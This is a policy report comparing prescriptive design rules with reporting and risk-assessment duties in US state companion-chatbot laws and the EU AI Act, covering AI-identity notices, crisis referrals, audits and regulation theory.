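# Prescriptive Design Rules versus Reporting and Risk-Assessment Duties in AI Legislation

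## The two kinds of duty and the laws that contain them

Laws on artificial intelligence impose two broad kinds of duty on companies. One governs what a product must or must not do, and the other governs what the company must find out, record, publish or give to a regulator. The chatbot laws that US states have passed since 2025 include both kinds. In New York, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), reproduced by Public.Law, requires the company behind an AI companion to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. In California, Senate Bill 1119, published by CalMatters (2026), requires the company to perform and document a "comprehensive risk assessment" about children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot.

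An engineer could build the New York notice from the statute alone, but the Californian statute supplies only the headings of the assessment, and the company has to supply the tests and findings. This difference matters for AI because companies replace the model underneath a chatbot far more often than legislatures amend a statute, so a duty that made sense for one model may be useless for the next.

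### Terms

The New York notice is a *prescriptive design rule*, a legal duty that specifies what a product must or must not do, such as showing a message or withholding a feature. The Californian assessment is a *process duty*, which requires a company to carry out and document a procedure but leaves most of the content to the company. Requirements for independent audits are also process duties. A *reporting duty* requires a company to give information to a regulator or publish it.

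Legislators use the word "disclosure" for two different duties. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a "clear and conspicuous disclosure" to the user that the chatbot is not human, and two sections later requires the company to "publicly disclose" its suicide-prevention procedures on its website. The first is a line of text inside a conversation, while the second is a publication that a journalist or regulator might read but most users never will. This report calls the message to the user an *AI notice* and counts it as a design rule, because the law dictates it as product behaviour. It uses "disclosure duty" only for reporting duties.

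Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes the required conduct in advance ("every three hours"), while a standard leaves a court or regulator to judge the conduct afterwards ("reasonable measures"). Either kind of duty can take either form, so a prescriptive design rule can be a standard despite its name. Washington's act, for example, requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, without specifying the measures.

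When a design duty lets a company choose the means, compliance starts to depend on the company's process as well. In August 2026 Colorado's attorney general proposed rules on what "reasonable measures" and "technically feasible measures" mean in the state's chatbot law. The proposed factors for judging a company's measures include how well it tested, monitored and fixed its safeguards, and what records it kept (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*).

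Most of the state laws apply to a *companion chatbot*, roughly a conversational AI that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, but exempts customer-service bots, most video-game characters and simple voice assistants. Other states set different boundaries. The duties fall on the *operator*, the company that makes the chatbot available to users. The EU AI Act divides that role between a "provider", which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses the system in its work.

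The duty to provide a *crisis referral* has features of both a design duty and a process duty. A crisis referral directs a user who expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis line or a similar service. The referral itself is product behaviour, but legislatures usually require it through a duty to have a "protocol", and they place that protocol differently. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion unless the companion itself "contains a protocol" for detecting and addressing such expressions, which makes the protocol a property of the product. In California, the operator "maintains a protocol" and must publish it, which is closer to a process duty with one fixed element.

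### Where the state laws came from

The state laws developed as families sued AI companies over the deaths of teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a platform for talking with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversation with one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI over his exchanges with ChatGPT. California's SB 1119, Adam's Law, is named after him. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2026 analysis of the bill cited "several high-profile incidents" in which users harmed or killed themselves. Jones and Wirz, in *AI chatbot regulatory developments*, also trace the wave of chatbot bills to recent lawsuits involving minors.

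New York acted for broader reasons. Its legislature passed the first companion law in the state budget of spring 2025, before the Raine family sued, and Governor Kathy Hochul spoke mainly about loneliness. WSHU (2025), a public radio station, reported her concern that teenagers were turning to chatbots for emotional support and that companies design these systems to keep users engaged. This is a concern about dependence, which a crisis line does not address and which many clauses of the later laws cover.

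That first New York law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, 2025). Oregon and Washington enacted their laws in March 2026, and Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes both as following California's lead but going further in places. Colorado's governor signed a broader law on 29 May.

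As of 1 September 2026, Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws: the five above plus Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island. Jones and Wirz list fifteen because they include laws on customer-service and health chatbots. According to Tobey and colleagues, only the New York, California and Hawaii laws were in force by that date, and the other nine take effect in 2027. However, *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives 1 October 2026 for Connecticut. All twelve laws require an AI notice and a crisis protocol.

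Two states already on the list enacted further laws in the autumn. California enacted SB 1119 on 10 September, in a package that also restricts teenagers' use of social media (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). In New York, Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October, banning a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18. Eight states had sued OpenAI earlier that month for allegedly harming children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

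### What each law contains

The comparison also includes the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, because it is a general law on AI and puts the two kinds of duty in separate articles, which makes them easier to see. Five of its articles matter most here.

The table lists only the main duties. Age checks count as design rules because the product performs them on the user. EU dates come from the text adopted in 2024.

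| Law | In force | Prescriptive design rules | Reporting duties | Process duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Article 47 | 5 Nov 2025 | AI notice; crisis detection and referral | None | None |
| California SB 243 | 1 Jan 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | AI notice; crisis referral; break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors | Publish the crisis protocol; report yearly to the state Office of Suicide Prevention | Maintain a crisis protocol |
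| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Most duties 1 July 2027; first audits due by 1 Jan 2029 for existing chatbots | For children: periodic AI notice, crisis referral, default time limits, memory off by default, measures against listed behaviours, advertising limits; age checks | Publish a child safety policy; send an audit summary to the attorney general and post one online | Risk assessment before release or substantial modification; independent audits; interface testing |
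| New York S9051B | 1 Jan 2027 | Twelve banned features for minors; age checks | None | None |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Duties from 1 Jan 2027; reports from 1 July 2027 | AI notice; crisis referral; no engagement rewards for minors; measures against sexual content and simulated dependence; age checks | Report yearly to the attorney general's office | Implement a crisis protocol |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 Jan 2027 | AI notice, hourly for minors; crisis referral; measures against claiming to be human and against manipulative engagement of minors | Publish the protocol and the yearly number of referrals | Maintain a crisis protocol |
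| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 Jan 2027 | AI notice; crisis referral; break reminders and behaviour limits for minors | Publish the protocol and a yearly report with the number of referrals | Maintain a crisis protocol that uses evidence-based detection |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 Feb 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation and exploiting vulnerability due to age | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | 2 Aug 2026 for most high-risk systems; the Commission proposed a delay in Nov 2025 | None | None | Risk management system across the life of a high-risk system |
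| EU AI Act, Article 27 | As Article 9 | None | Notify the national authority of the result | Fundamental rights impact assessment by certain deployers |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 Aug 2026 | AI notice; marking and labelling of AI-generated content | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 Aug 2025 | None | Report serious incidents | Evaluate the most capable general-purpose models; assess and mitigate systemic risks |

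Articles 9 and 27 would usually not apply to a companion chatbot, because they cover "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Articles 5 and 50 do apply to the chatbot, and Article 55 applies to the large model underneath it if that model is powerful enough.

Of the seven state laws, New York's two contain only design rules, and the other five mix all three kinds of duty. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which is typical of the five, sets a three-hour reminder for minors, requires the operator to draw on clinical best practice in deciding how to respond when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, and requires a yearly public count of referrals. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) summarises a similar combination in Colorado's law,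 and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) adds that the state must publish the yearly reports.

Labels for whole laws therefore mislead, because one law can contain both kinds of duty. Levy's report contrasts New York's ban on chatbot behaviours with California's new requirement to assess risks and submit to audit, which fairly describes what is new in each law. But California's SB 1119 also lists fourteen behaviours that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, and it caps a child's use by default at one hour per session and two hours per day. Those caps are highly prescriptive. Trade associations that opposed the bill objected to its "overly prescriptive and burdensome" obligations, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

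The laws also do not show a simple progression from one kind of duty to the other. The Wiley Rein article describes states moving from transparency to a "risk-based approach", meaning heavier duties for riskier uses of chatbots. Such an approach need not require anyone to assess risk. Seven weeks after California enacted its risk-assessment requirement, New York responded to much the same concern about children by banning twelve features, without requiring any assessment. Comparing individual duties is therefore more useful than comparing whole laws.

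### When a duty stays meaningful

A duty *stays meaningful* if, after the product changes, the duty still covers the product, compliance still reduces the harm the duty was written for, and outsiders can still check compliance. These are tests of coverage, effect and verifiability, and a duty can easily pass one and fail another.

Which products a law covers depends mostly on its definitions. According to Morrison Foerster, New York's Article 47 defines an AI companion as a system that remembers past interactions to personalise new ones, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. Because all three features are required, an operator could remove the unprompted emotional questions and argue that the law no longer applies, even if users confide in the chatbot exactly as before. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) closes that gap with a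 much wider definition that covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Most general-purpose assistants seem to fit this definition.

Process duties have a second coverage problem, because they need a new trigger when the product changes. SB 1119 ties its risk assessment to a *substantial modification*, an update that "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. The operator will initially decide which updates qualify.

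Judging a law's effect requires knowing what harm the legislature had in mind. The Washington legislature's findings name emotional dependency, blurring of the line between human and artificial interaction, exposure of minors to sexual material, and reinforcement of suicidal thinking. An AI notice plausibly helps with the blurring, but it may do little for a teenager who knows the companion is software and depends on it anyway. If newer models make dependence the larger problem, an operator could show every notice on time while the harm grew. A risk assessment doesn't protect anyone unless the operator acts on it. SB 1119 addresses this by also requiring the operator to take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it finds, so the assessment's effect depends on how thoroughly the operator looks for them.

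The New York notice is the easiest requirement to verify, because anyone with an account can check whether it appears on time, whatever model the chatbot uses. Some of the twelve features banned in S9051B are harder to check. An outsider can test whether a chatbot flatters its users, but two testers may disagree about what counts as flattery, and a chatbot that behaves well in a short test may behave differently after weeks of conversation. California's risk assessment is harder still to verify, since the document stays with the company. The auditor may see the records, the attorney general receives a summary of the audit and can demand the full report "for cause", and the public gets a high-level summary on the operator's website.

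## What regulation theory predicts about rules, standards and self-assessment

Lawyers and economists have long debated how precise a law should be, and two lines of that work apply to the duties in the chatbot laws. One compares the costs of rules and standards, and the other is about when in a company's work a law should intervene.

### The cost of writing a law and the cost of applying it

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between a rule and a standard largely as a question of when somebody works out what the law requires. With a rule, the legislature does this in advance, whereas with a standard, companies do it when they decide how to act and a court does it again when it judges what they did. Rules therefore usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply, which makes them the cheaper choice when the same situation comes up often.

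Suppose a legislature wants users to know that they are talking to software. It can write a rule that fixes the wording and timing of a notice, or a standard that tells companies to take reasonable steps to inform users. In this example, with invented figures, the rule costs 100 to research and write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while the standard costs 20 to write and 5 per application. After *n* applications the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 20 + 5*n*. Both total 120 after 20 applications, and beyond that the rule is cheaper.

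Now suppose the products change so much in a year that the legislature must rewrite the rule, while the "reasonable steps" standard can stay as it is. In the second year the rule again costs 100 + *n*, but the standard costs only 5*n*. The rule is now cheaper only if it is applied more than 25 times a year.

| Applications in the period | Rule, first period | Standard, first period | Rule, rewritten in a later period | Standard, later period |
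|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 70 | 110 | 50 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| 25 | 125 | 145 | 125 | 125 |
| 40 | 140 | 220 | 140 | 200 |

The threshold rises only from 20 to 25, less than complaints about outdated rules might suggest. The frequency of rewriting matters much more. In a market with 60 applications a year, a rule that never needs rewriting costs 60 a year after the initial drafting, however fast the products change. A rule that needs rewriting every year costs 160, against 300 for the standard. If the rule needs rewriting every three months, each version gets only 15 applications, and the rule costs 115 a quarter against 75 for the standard. Fast-changing products therefore put rules at a disadvantage when each version is replaced before it has been applied often enough to recover its drafting cost.

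An "application" here means an occasion when somebody has to work out what the law requires of a particular product. Displaying a message doesn't count as one, since a chatbot can show millions of notices after one engineer has read the statute once. The number of applications therefore depends on how many operators there are, how often they have to reconsider their products, and how many disputes reach a regulator or court.

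Two of the example's assumptions may not hold. First, rewriting a rule may cost far less than writing it, because changing "three hours" to "one hour" takes little research. If a rewrite costs 40 instead of 100, the rule becomes cheaper than the standard after only 10 applications. Second, the cost of applying a standard can change. Once a court or regulator has interpreted "reasonable measures", companies can rely on that interpretation, which makes the standard cheaper to apply until a new kind of product makes the interpretation useless. Colorado's attorney general, in proposing rules on what "reasonable measures" means, is doing some of the drafting that the legislature left undone.

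Kaplow also argued that companies are more likely to comply with the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. An operator that can't tell what "reasonable" requires may guess, or do little and wait for a lawsuit. A standard can therefore lead to less compliance than a rule, even if it costs less.

He also separated the choice between rules and standards from how detailed a law should be. New York's interval of three hours for everyone is a simple rule. Washington's is more detailed because it requires an hourly notice for minors, but it is still a rule. Critics who call a fixed interval crude are often objecting to its simplicity, and a legislature can meet that objection by doing the work of writing a more detailed rule.

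### When the law falls behind

Real legislatures are slower to rewrite outdated rules than the one in the worked example, which does so immediately. Legal scholars call this lag the "pacing problem", a phrase Gary Marchant used in the title of a 2011 chapter. Lyria Bennett Moses had written in 2007 about "the law's race to keep up with technological change". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites this literature in comparing ways to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It concludes that rules for emerging technologies need frequent updates, which are difficult to make, while "principles", its word for broad standards, last longer.

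An outdated rule can miss products or conduct that cause the harm it was meant to prevent, or it can cover ones that don't. The narrow definition in New York's Article 47 risks missing harmful products. The state enacted a wider definition just under a year after the article took effect, but for a different set of duties. That is quick for a legislature, but software companies can change their products faster. California's SB 1119 shows how the opposite error could occur. It requires a chatbot's memory to be off by default for children, which might also stop the chatbot from recalling that a child had mentioned self-harm the day before.

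A legislature that makes today's best safeguard compulsory gives companies little reason to develop a better one. If a statute required keyword filters for suicidal language, for instance, operators would have less reason to invest in a system that took context into account. Oregon avoids this by requiring "evidence-based" detection without naming a method.

I think people who favour standards for this reason overrate what vagueness can do.

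Even a broad duty applies only to products that meet the statute's definitions, so a duty to take "reasonable measures" does not protect users of a product outside them. When the duty does cover a new danger, someone still has to notice the danger and persuade a regulator or court that the duty applies.

Some rules go out of date faster than others. A rule that chatbots must tell users every three hours that they are talking to an AI depends only on the time and on the chatbot being software, which model updates don't change. A list of banned behaviours depends on how chatbots behaved when the legislature wrote it. A rule that targets only one route to a harm can also fail even when everyone obeys it. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives an example from another field, a ban on using race as a variable in AI models. Developers could comply fully while their models continued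 to discriminate through variables that correlate with race, such as zip codes.

### Planning, acting and results

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) set out the framework behind that argument. It divides a company's work into planning, acting and producing results, and classifies regulation by the stage at which it intervenes. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation sets a result and leaves the method open. Management-based regulation requires the company to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them.

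For example, a food safety regulator could require meat plants to install a particular machine, or it could limit the Salmonella in the finished meat. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture mainly chose management-based regulation. It required each plant to identify the points in its process where it could control contamination, set a limit at each point, monitor those limits and correct any failure. The department added bacterial testing as a supplement, so the programme combined two of the approaches, much as the chatbot laws do.

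This classification is independent of the distinction between rules and standards. The US Environmental Protection Agency lists eight subjects that a chemical plant's operating procedures must address, while Massachusetts asks firms for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. Both duties are management-based, but the federal one is much closer to a rule. Coglianese and Lazer argue that inspectors can't fairly judge compliance with a very vague planning duty, while a very detailed one removes the flexibility that justified it.

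Their choice among the three approaches turns on two conditions:

- Prescribing technology works best when firms are alike. Coglianese and Lazer mean this in two senses: most firms operate similarly at a given time, and their technology stays stable over time.
- Prescribing performance works when the government can measure the result, or a good proxy for it, at reasonable cost.

The case for management-based regulation is strongest when firms differ or keep changing and the government can't readily measure results. Firms then know much more than the regulator about their own risks. Coglianese and Lazer add that the benefit isn't guaranteed, because the regulator still has to get firms both to take public goals seriously in their plans and to carry those plans out.

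Companion chatbots seem to fail both conditions for the harms that worry legislatures most. The products range from role-playing apps to general assistants, and operators keep changing the underlying models. Suicide is rare, has many causes and happens outside the conversation. Dependence may build up over weeks, and an outsider would struggle to measure it. Coglianese and Crum similarly call fixed design standards and uniform performance tests unrealistic for AI as a whole, and they consider performance tests especially difficult for generative AI because it has so many uses.

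That argument is weaker for a single duty than for AI as a whole. Chatbots differ enormously, but every one can display a sentence saying that it is an AI. For that duty, the firms are alike and will probably remain so. Coglianese and Crum accept targeted exceptions of this kind, such as a requirement that a chatbot give crisis hotline information when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. The two conditions are therefore more useful when applied to each duty separately.

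### Where the chatbot duties fit

| Duty | Type | Are chatbots alike in the way that matters? | Can outsiders measure the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice at fixed intervals | Technology-based | Yes | They can see the notice, but its effect on users is harder to measure |
| Crisis referral | Technology-based for the message; management-based for the protocol | Yes for the message; no for detecting who needs it | Partly, through test conversations |
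| Time limits, break reminders, memory settings and age checks | Technology-based | Mostly | They can check the feature more easily than its effect |
| Banned behaviours | Mostly performance-based | No | Partly, though testers may disagree |
| Reports and published policies | Depends on the purpose | No | They can see the publication, but not always whether it is accurate |
| Risk assessments | Management-based | No, and the duty does not need them to be | Only with access to the company's records |
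| Independent audits | A check on management-based duties | No | Partly, through summaries |

Bans on specific behaviours are hard to classify. A ban on flattery is performance-based because it prescribes a result in the conversation and lets developers choose how to achieve it. But flattery is only a proxy for the dependence that the legislature wants to prevent. None of the main duties in these state laws limits the harm itself, for example by setting a maximum share of suicidal users whom the chatbot fails to refer for help. A ban is therefore useful only as long as the banned behaviour remains a good proxy for the harm.

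Coglianese and Lazer classify reporting duties by their purpose. If the goal is to inform the public, the law can prescribe either the exact form of publication or the result. If the goal is to make managers pay attention to a problem by requiring them to count it, the duty is a simple form of management-based regulation. The yearly count of crisis referrals that Washington requires could serve either purpose.

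Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to explain the incentive problem with risk assessments. Planning costs a firm *C*, and the firm expects to gain *E(M)* from carrying out the resulting plan. If *E(M)* is greater than *C*, the firm will plan without any law. Planning reveals the actual payoff, *M*, and the firm carries out the plan voluntarily only if *M* is positive. If planning doesn't look worthwhile but the plan turns out to be profitable, the law need only require planning. If neither planning nor carrying out the plan is profitable, which Coglianese and Lazer think is the most common case, the law has to require both, as SB 1119 does.

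Requiring firms to fix the hazards they find can discourage them from looking. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it, so planning has an expected value of $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard that the regulator will make the firm fix for $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan. A Californian operator can't lawfully skip its assessment, but it can test less thoroughly. It has a reason to do so if thorough testing might show that long conversations deepen children's dependence, because the remedy could reduce usage.

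The regulator therefore has to judge how good the assessment is, as well as check that it was done. Coglianese and Crum favour management-based regulation and cite cases where it reduced pollution and food-borne illness. But they warn that without continuing oversight companies may produce their analyses only as a formality, and they conclude that some form of auditing is necessary.

### Large and small companies

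A common objection to standards is that they favour firms with large legal departments. Each operator pays much of the cost of applying a standard. In the worked example, a legal opinion on "reasonable measures" costs about as much for an app with ten thousand users as for one with ten million. Risk assessments and audits can have the same effect, because part of their cost doesn't depend on the company's size.

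The objection bears on the advice of Schuett and colleagues, who recommend that governments begin with broad principles for frontier AI, have regulators and third parties watch compliance closely, build up expertise, and probably move towards rules over time. This fits Kaplow's analysis, since a rule is more worthwhile once the right conduct has stopped changing. But one of their stated assumptions is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. That is plausible for OpenAI or Google and much less so for a five-person company that builds a companion app on somebody else's model. Schuett and colleagues say that more rules might be preferable if their assumptions fail.

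Fixed rules don't always help small firms, though. Age checks and time limits cost money to build, and different rules in a dozen states multiply the work. A standard also lets a regulator expect less of a small operator than of a large one, which a uniform rule does not. The objection that standards burden small firms is strongest against a vague duty with no official guidance. A regulator can weaken this objection by publishing a list of measures it will accept as sufficient, while leaving companies free to choose others.

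### Predictions

These theories support several predictions that later evidence could contradict:

1. AI notices at fixed intervals will survive changes of model without amendment, and operators will comply with them more consistently than with duties to take "reasonable measures". Widespread missing notices would count against Kaplow's view of how rules affect conduct. The theory gives no reason to expect that the notices will reduce dependence.
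2. Legislatures will revise definitions of covered products and lists of banned behaviours more often than notice intervals or the requirement to refer users to a crisis line.
3. Crisis messages will remain easy to check, but the share of at-risk users whom chatbots detect will vary between products and between versions of the same product. Yearly referral counts will then move when operators change their detection systems, even if users' distress does not.
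4. Under "reasonable measures", operators will adopt noticeably different safeguards until a regulator or court gives the phrase more content, and their safeguards will then become more alike.
5. Risk assessments will pick up new hazards sooner than statutes do, but without outside scrutiny they will seldom identify a risk that is expensive to fix. California offers a test, because most duties under SB 1119 begin about eighteen months before the first audits of existing chatbots are due. If operators make costly changes on the strength of their own assessments before auditors arrive, this prediction is wrong.
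6. Small operators will withdraw more often from states that require assessments and audits than from states that rely on fixed design rules, once differences in the size of those markets are taken into account.

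## Notices that the user is talking to an AI

All twelve state companion laws and the EU AI Act require an AI notice. An operator can meet most of these requirements by adding a sentence to a screen, so compliance costs little and the rules should remain workable through almost any change of model. The laws differ on who must see the notice, how often it must reappear, and whether the chatbot may later contradict it. There is much less evidence about whether the notice helps anyone.

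### Who must see a notice

New York and Washington require a notice for every user of a covered chatbot. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, requires one for adults only if the chatbot would mislead "a reasonable person" into believing it was human. Oregon applies nearly the same test. The Washington State Legislature's original bill also contained the reasonable-person condition, but legislators removed it before the bill passed.

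California's duty depends on whether people would mistake the chatbot for a human. A more convincing voice misleads more people, which triggers the duty. As people get used to chatbots, fewer of them make the mistake, and the duty can lapse even though the product hasn't changed. The condition also makes users who are heavily invested in the relationship the least likely to be owed a notice, because someone who has chosen a companion's name, face and backstory can hardly have mistaken it for a person. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) raises this problem for platforms on which users build their own characters.

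Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has a similar exception. Providers must design their systems to inform people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Frei and Sparzynski reported an argument that the exception might cover ChatGPT because everybody knows what it is. On 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty began to apply, the European Commission issued its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which largely rule out that argument. The Commission reasons that people can know chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one. It confines the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A provider can't rely on it if the system is open to a public that includes children, elderly people or others who would find the AI harder to spot.

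A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies for the exception. So does a character in a single-player game, if every player would realise that no other human could be taking part. The guidelines don't bind the courts, though, and the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the exception more broadly.

Under the US laws, an operator's duties toward minors depend on what it knows. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) ranks SB 243 as the narrowest of three laws, because its extra duties apply only when the operator actually knows that a user is a minor. Washington's law also covers chatbots "directed to minors" but doesn't define the phrase. Oregon's duties begin when the operator "has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, which could include hints in the conversation. Under SB 243, an operator that never asks about age has few extra notices to show. California's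 SB 1119 removes that advantage by requiring operators to either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, including the notice.

### When it appears and how often

The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) fixes the timing of notices but leaves their wording fairly open. The operator must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice at the beginning of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice is not required more than once a day. Each notice must state, in speech or writing, that the user is not communicating with a human.

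An earlier bill, also published by the New York State Senate, prescribed the exact wording of the notice and required written notices to be in bold capitals of at least 16-point type. Compliance with a fixed script would have been easier to check. Because the law doesn't prescribe one, operators can adapt the message to a child or a small screen, and the law may be less vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge.

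| Law | Who gets a notice | First notice | Repeats | Limits on contradicting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Article 47 | Every user | Start of an interaction, at least once a day | Every three hours of continuing interaction | None |
| California SB 243 | Anyone, if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human; every known minor | No time fixed | For known minors, every three hours, with a reminder to take a break | None |
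| California SB 1119 | Children | No time fixed | "Periodically during extended interactions" | Reasonable measures against claims to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Washington HB 2225 | Every user | Start of the interaction | Every three hours; every hour for minors | Reasonable measures against claims to be human and other output that conflicts with the notice |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), as the Commission reads it | Everyone, unless the AI is obvious | By the first interaction | Usually none; probably needed for companions and vulnerable users | The system must identify itself when someone asks or seems confused |

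Washington's hourly notice for minors may also affect adults. Gluck expects some operators will find it simpler to show everyone an hourly notice than to keep separate schedules for minors and adults. California and Oregon also require operators to remind minors to take a break, but Washington doesn't. That omission could matter, since a break reminder at least prompts the user to act.

SB 1119 replaces SB 243's three-hour rule for known minors with a standard. In the text published by CalMatters (2026), the operator must "reinforce" the notice periodically during extended interactions, in language and a format suited to a child. The statute defines neither "periodically" nor "extended". An outsider could detect a violation of New York's rule by timing the notices, but couldn't tell whether a 40-minute gap violates California's standard.

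There is good reason for the change, however, because SB 1119 limits a child's session to one hour by default. A three-hour reminder would never appear unless a parent lifted that limit. "Extended" presumably has to mean less than an hour, or the duty would do nothing for most children.

Article 50 leaves still more to the provider, because it requires clear information by the time of the first interaction but prescribes no technique. The Commission accepts banners, greetings, permanent badges and spoken statements. It does not accept a line in the terms of service, an invisible watermark, the label "assistant" or the statement "this system uses LLMs" when a provider uses one of them alone. "Assistant" is too ambiguous, and the statement about LLMs describes the technology without telling users what they are dealing with. Where children may use the system, they must be able to understand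 the notice.

The Commission warns that people may start to ignore a notice that appears too often, which it calls "banner blindness", and says that a single prominent notice before a person's first interaction will usually be enough. But it considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary" where users are vulnerable, where a conversation is immersive or emotionally sensitive, and where people may form attachments. It gives AI companions as an example. A companion provider in Europe therefore needs reminders, but has to choose the interval and justify it. US operators don't have to do this because the rules set the interval at three hours, though the statutes give no reason for choosing three hours rather than two or five.

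### What the chatbot may say afterwards

A notice that the user is talking to an AI does little good if the chatbot then claims to be human. New York's notice law and SB 243 don't address this. Washington requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, and from producing any other output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. An earlier version, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, required operators to prevent such claims outright. The softer wording is more realistic, because a language model's answers vary with the conversation and nobody can guarantee that it will never make such a claim. It also lets an operator argue after a failure that its measures were reasonable.

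The design of companion apps conflicts with a notice that the user is talking to an AI. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied five of the most widely used companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). One researcher followed a script in each app, from creating an account to cancelling a paid subscription, and others annotated the recordings. They judged all five highly anthropomorphic, meaning that the design invites users to treat the software as human. Paradot gives each character a job, a city and an age. Replika's character keeps a "diary", which helps create the illusion that it is active while the app is closed.

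An AI character that mentions its age and job directly contradicts the notice that the user is talking to an AI. Washington's act has no exception for role play. A court would probably allow fiction that an adult user had asked for, but it would have to rely on the word "reasonable" in the act to do so.

SB 1119 goes further for children, requiring operators to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. This clearly covers "I am a real girl." It is less clear whether it covers sentences like "I missed you today," which companion apps depend on, because they imply an emotion without claiming the capacity for one.

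The Commission expects the system to identify itself as an AI whenever someone asks about its nature or the exchange suggests that the person is confused. It does not list forbidden claims. According to Frei and Sparzynski, Utah already had a similar rule requiring mental health chatbots to answer truthfully.

After each update, the operator has to test again whether the chatbot claims to be human, because that depends on the model and the operator's instructions. The same is true of a notice that the chatbot delivers in its own greeting. A banner, by contrast, stays the same when the operator replaces the model.

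### Whether notices work

The main dispute concerns users who already know that they are talking to software and so learn nothing new from a reminder. In February 2026 Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, published an opinion paper on mandatory reminders in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they cite several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots became strongly attached even though they knew their companions weren't human.

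Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminders could backfire. People confide in chatbots partly because a chatbot won't judge them, tease them or tell the rest of the school, and confiding in someone makes people feel closer. Reminding users that the chatbot isn't human may therefore encourage them to confide more and become more attached. It may also make an isolated person lonelier by drawing attention to the fact that their only source of support isn't a person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that, in the worst case, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thinking. They mention a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. The case shows that such a wish can exist, but not that a reminder caused it.

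There is a tension in this argument. If users already know they are talking to an AI, repeating it shouldn't help or hurt much. A reminder can only hurt by bringing the fact to mind at a particular moment, and a reminder that does so might also prompt a lonely teenager to put the phone down and call a friend. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't claim to have settled which effect is larger. They accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts and call for research on wording and timing.

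Critics sometimes describe a harsher notice than the law requires. Higley's (2026) interview with Campos-Castillo in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* describes New York's law as requiring a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted text has no such requirement. Frei and Sparzynski would like notices to include roughly that message, and they point to a North Carolina proposal that would require companions to disclose that they are statistical models and do not experience emotions such as love. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right about isolated users, that fuller notice carries more risk than New York's shorter one.

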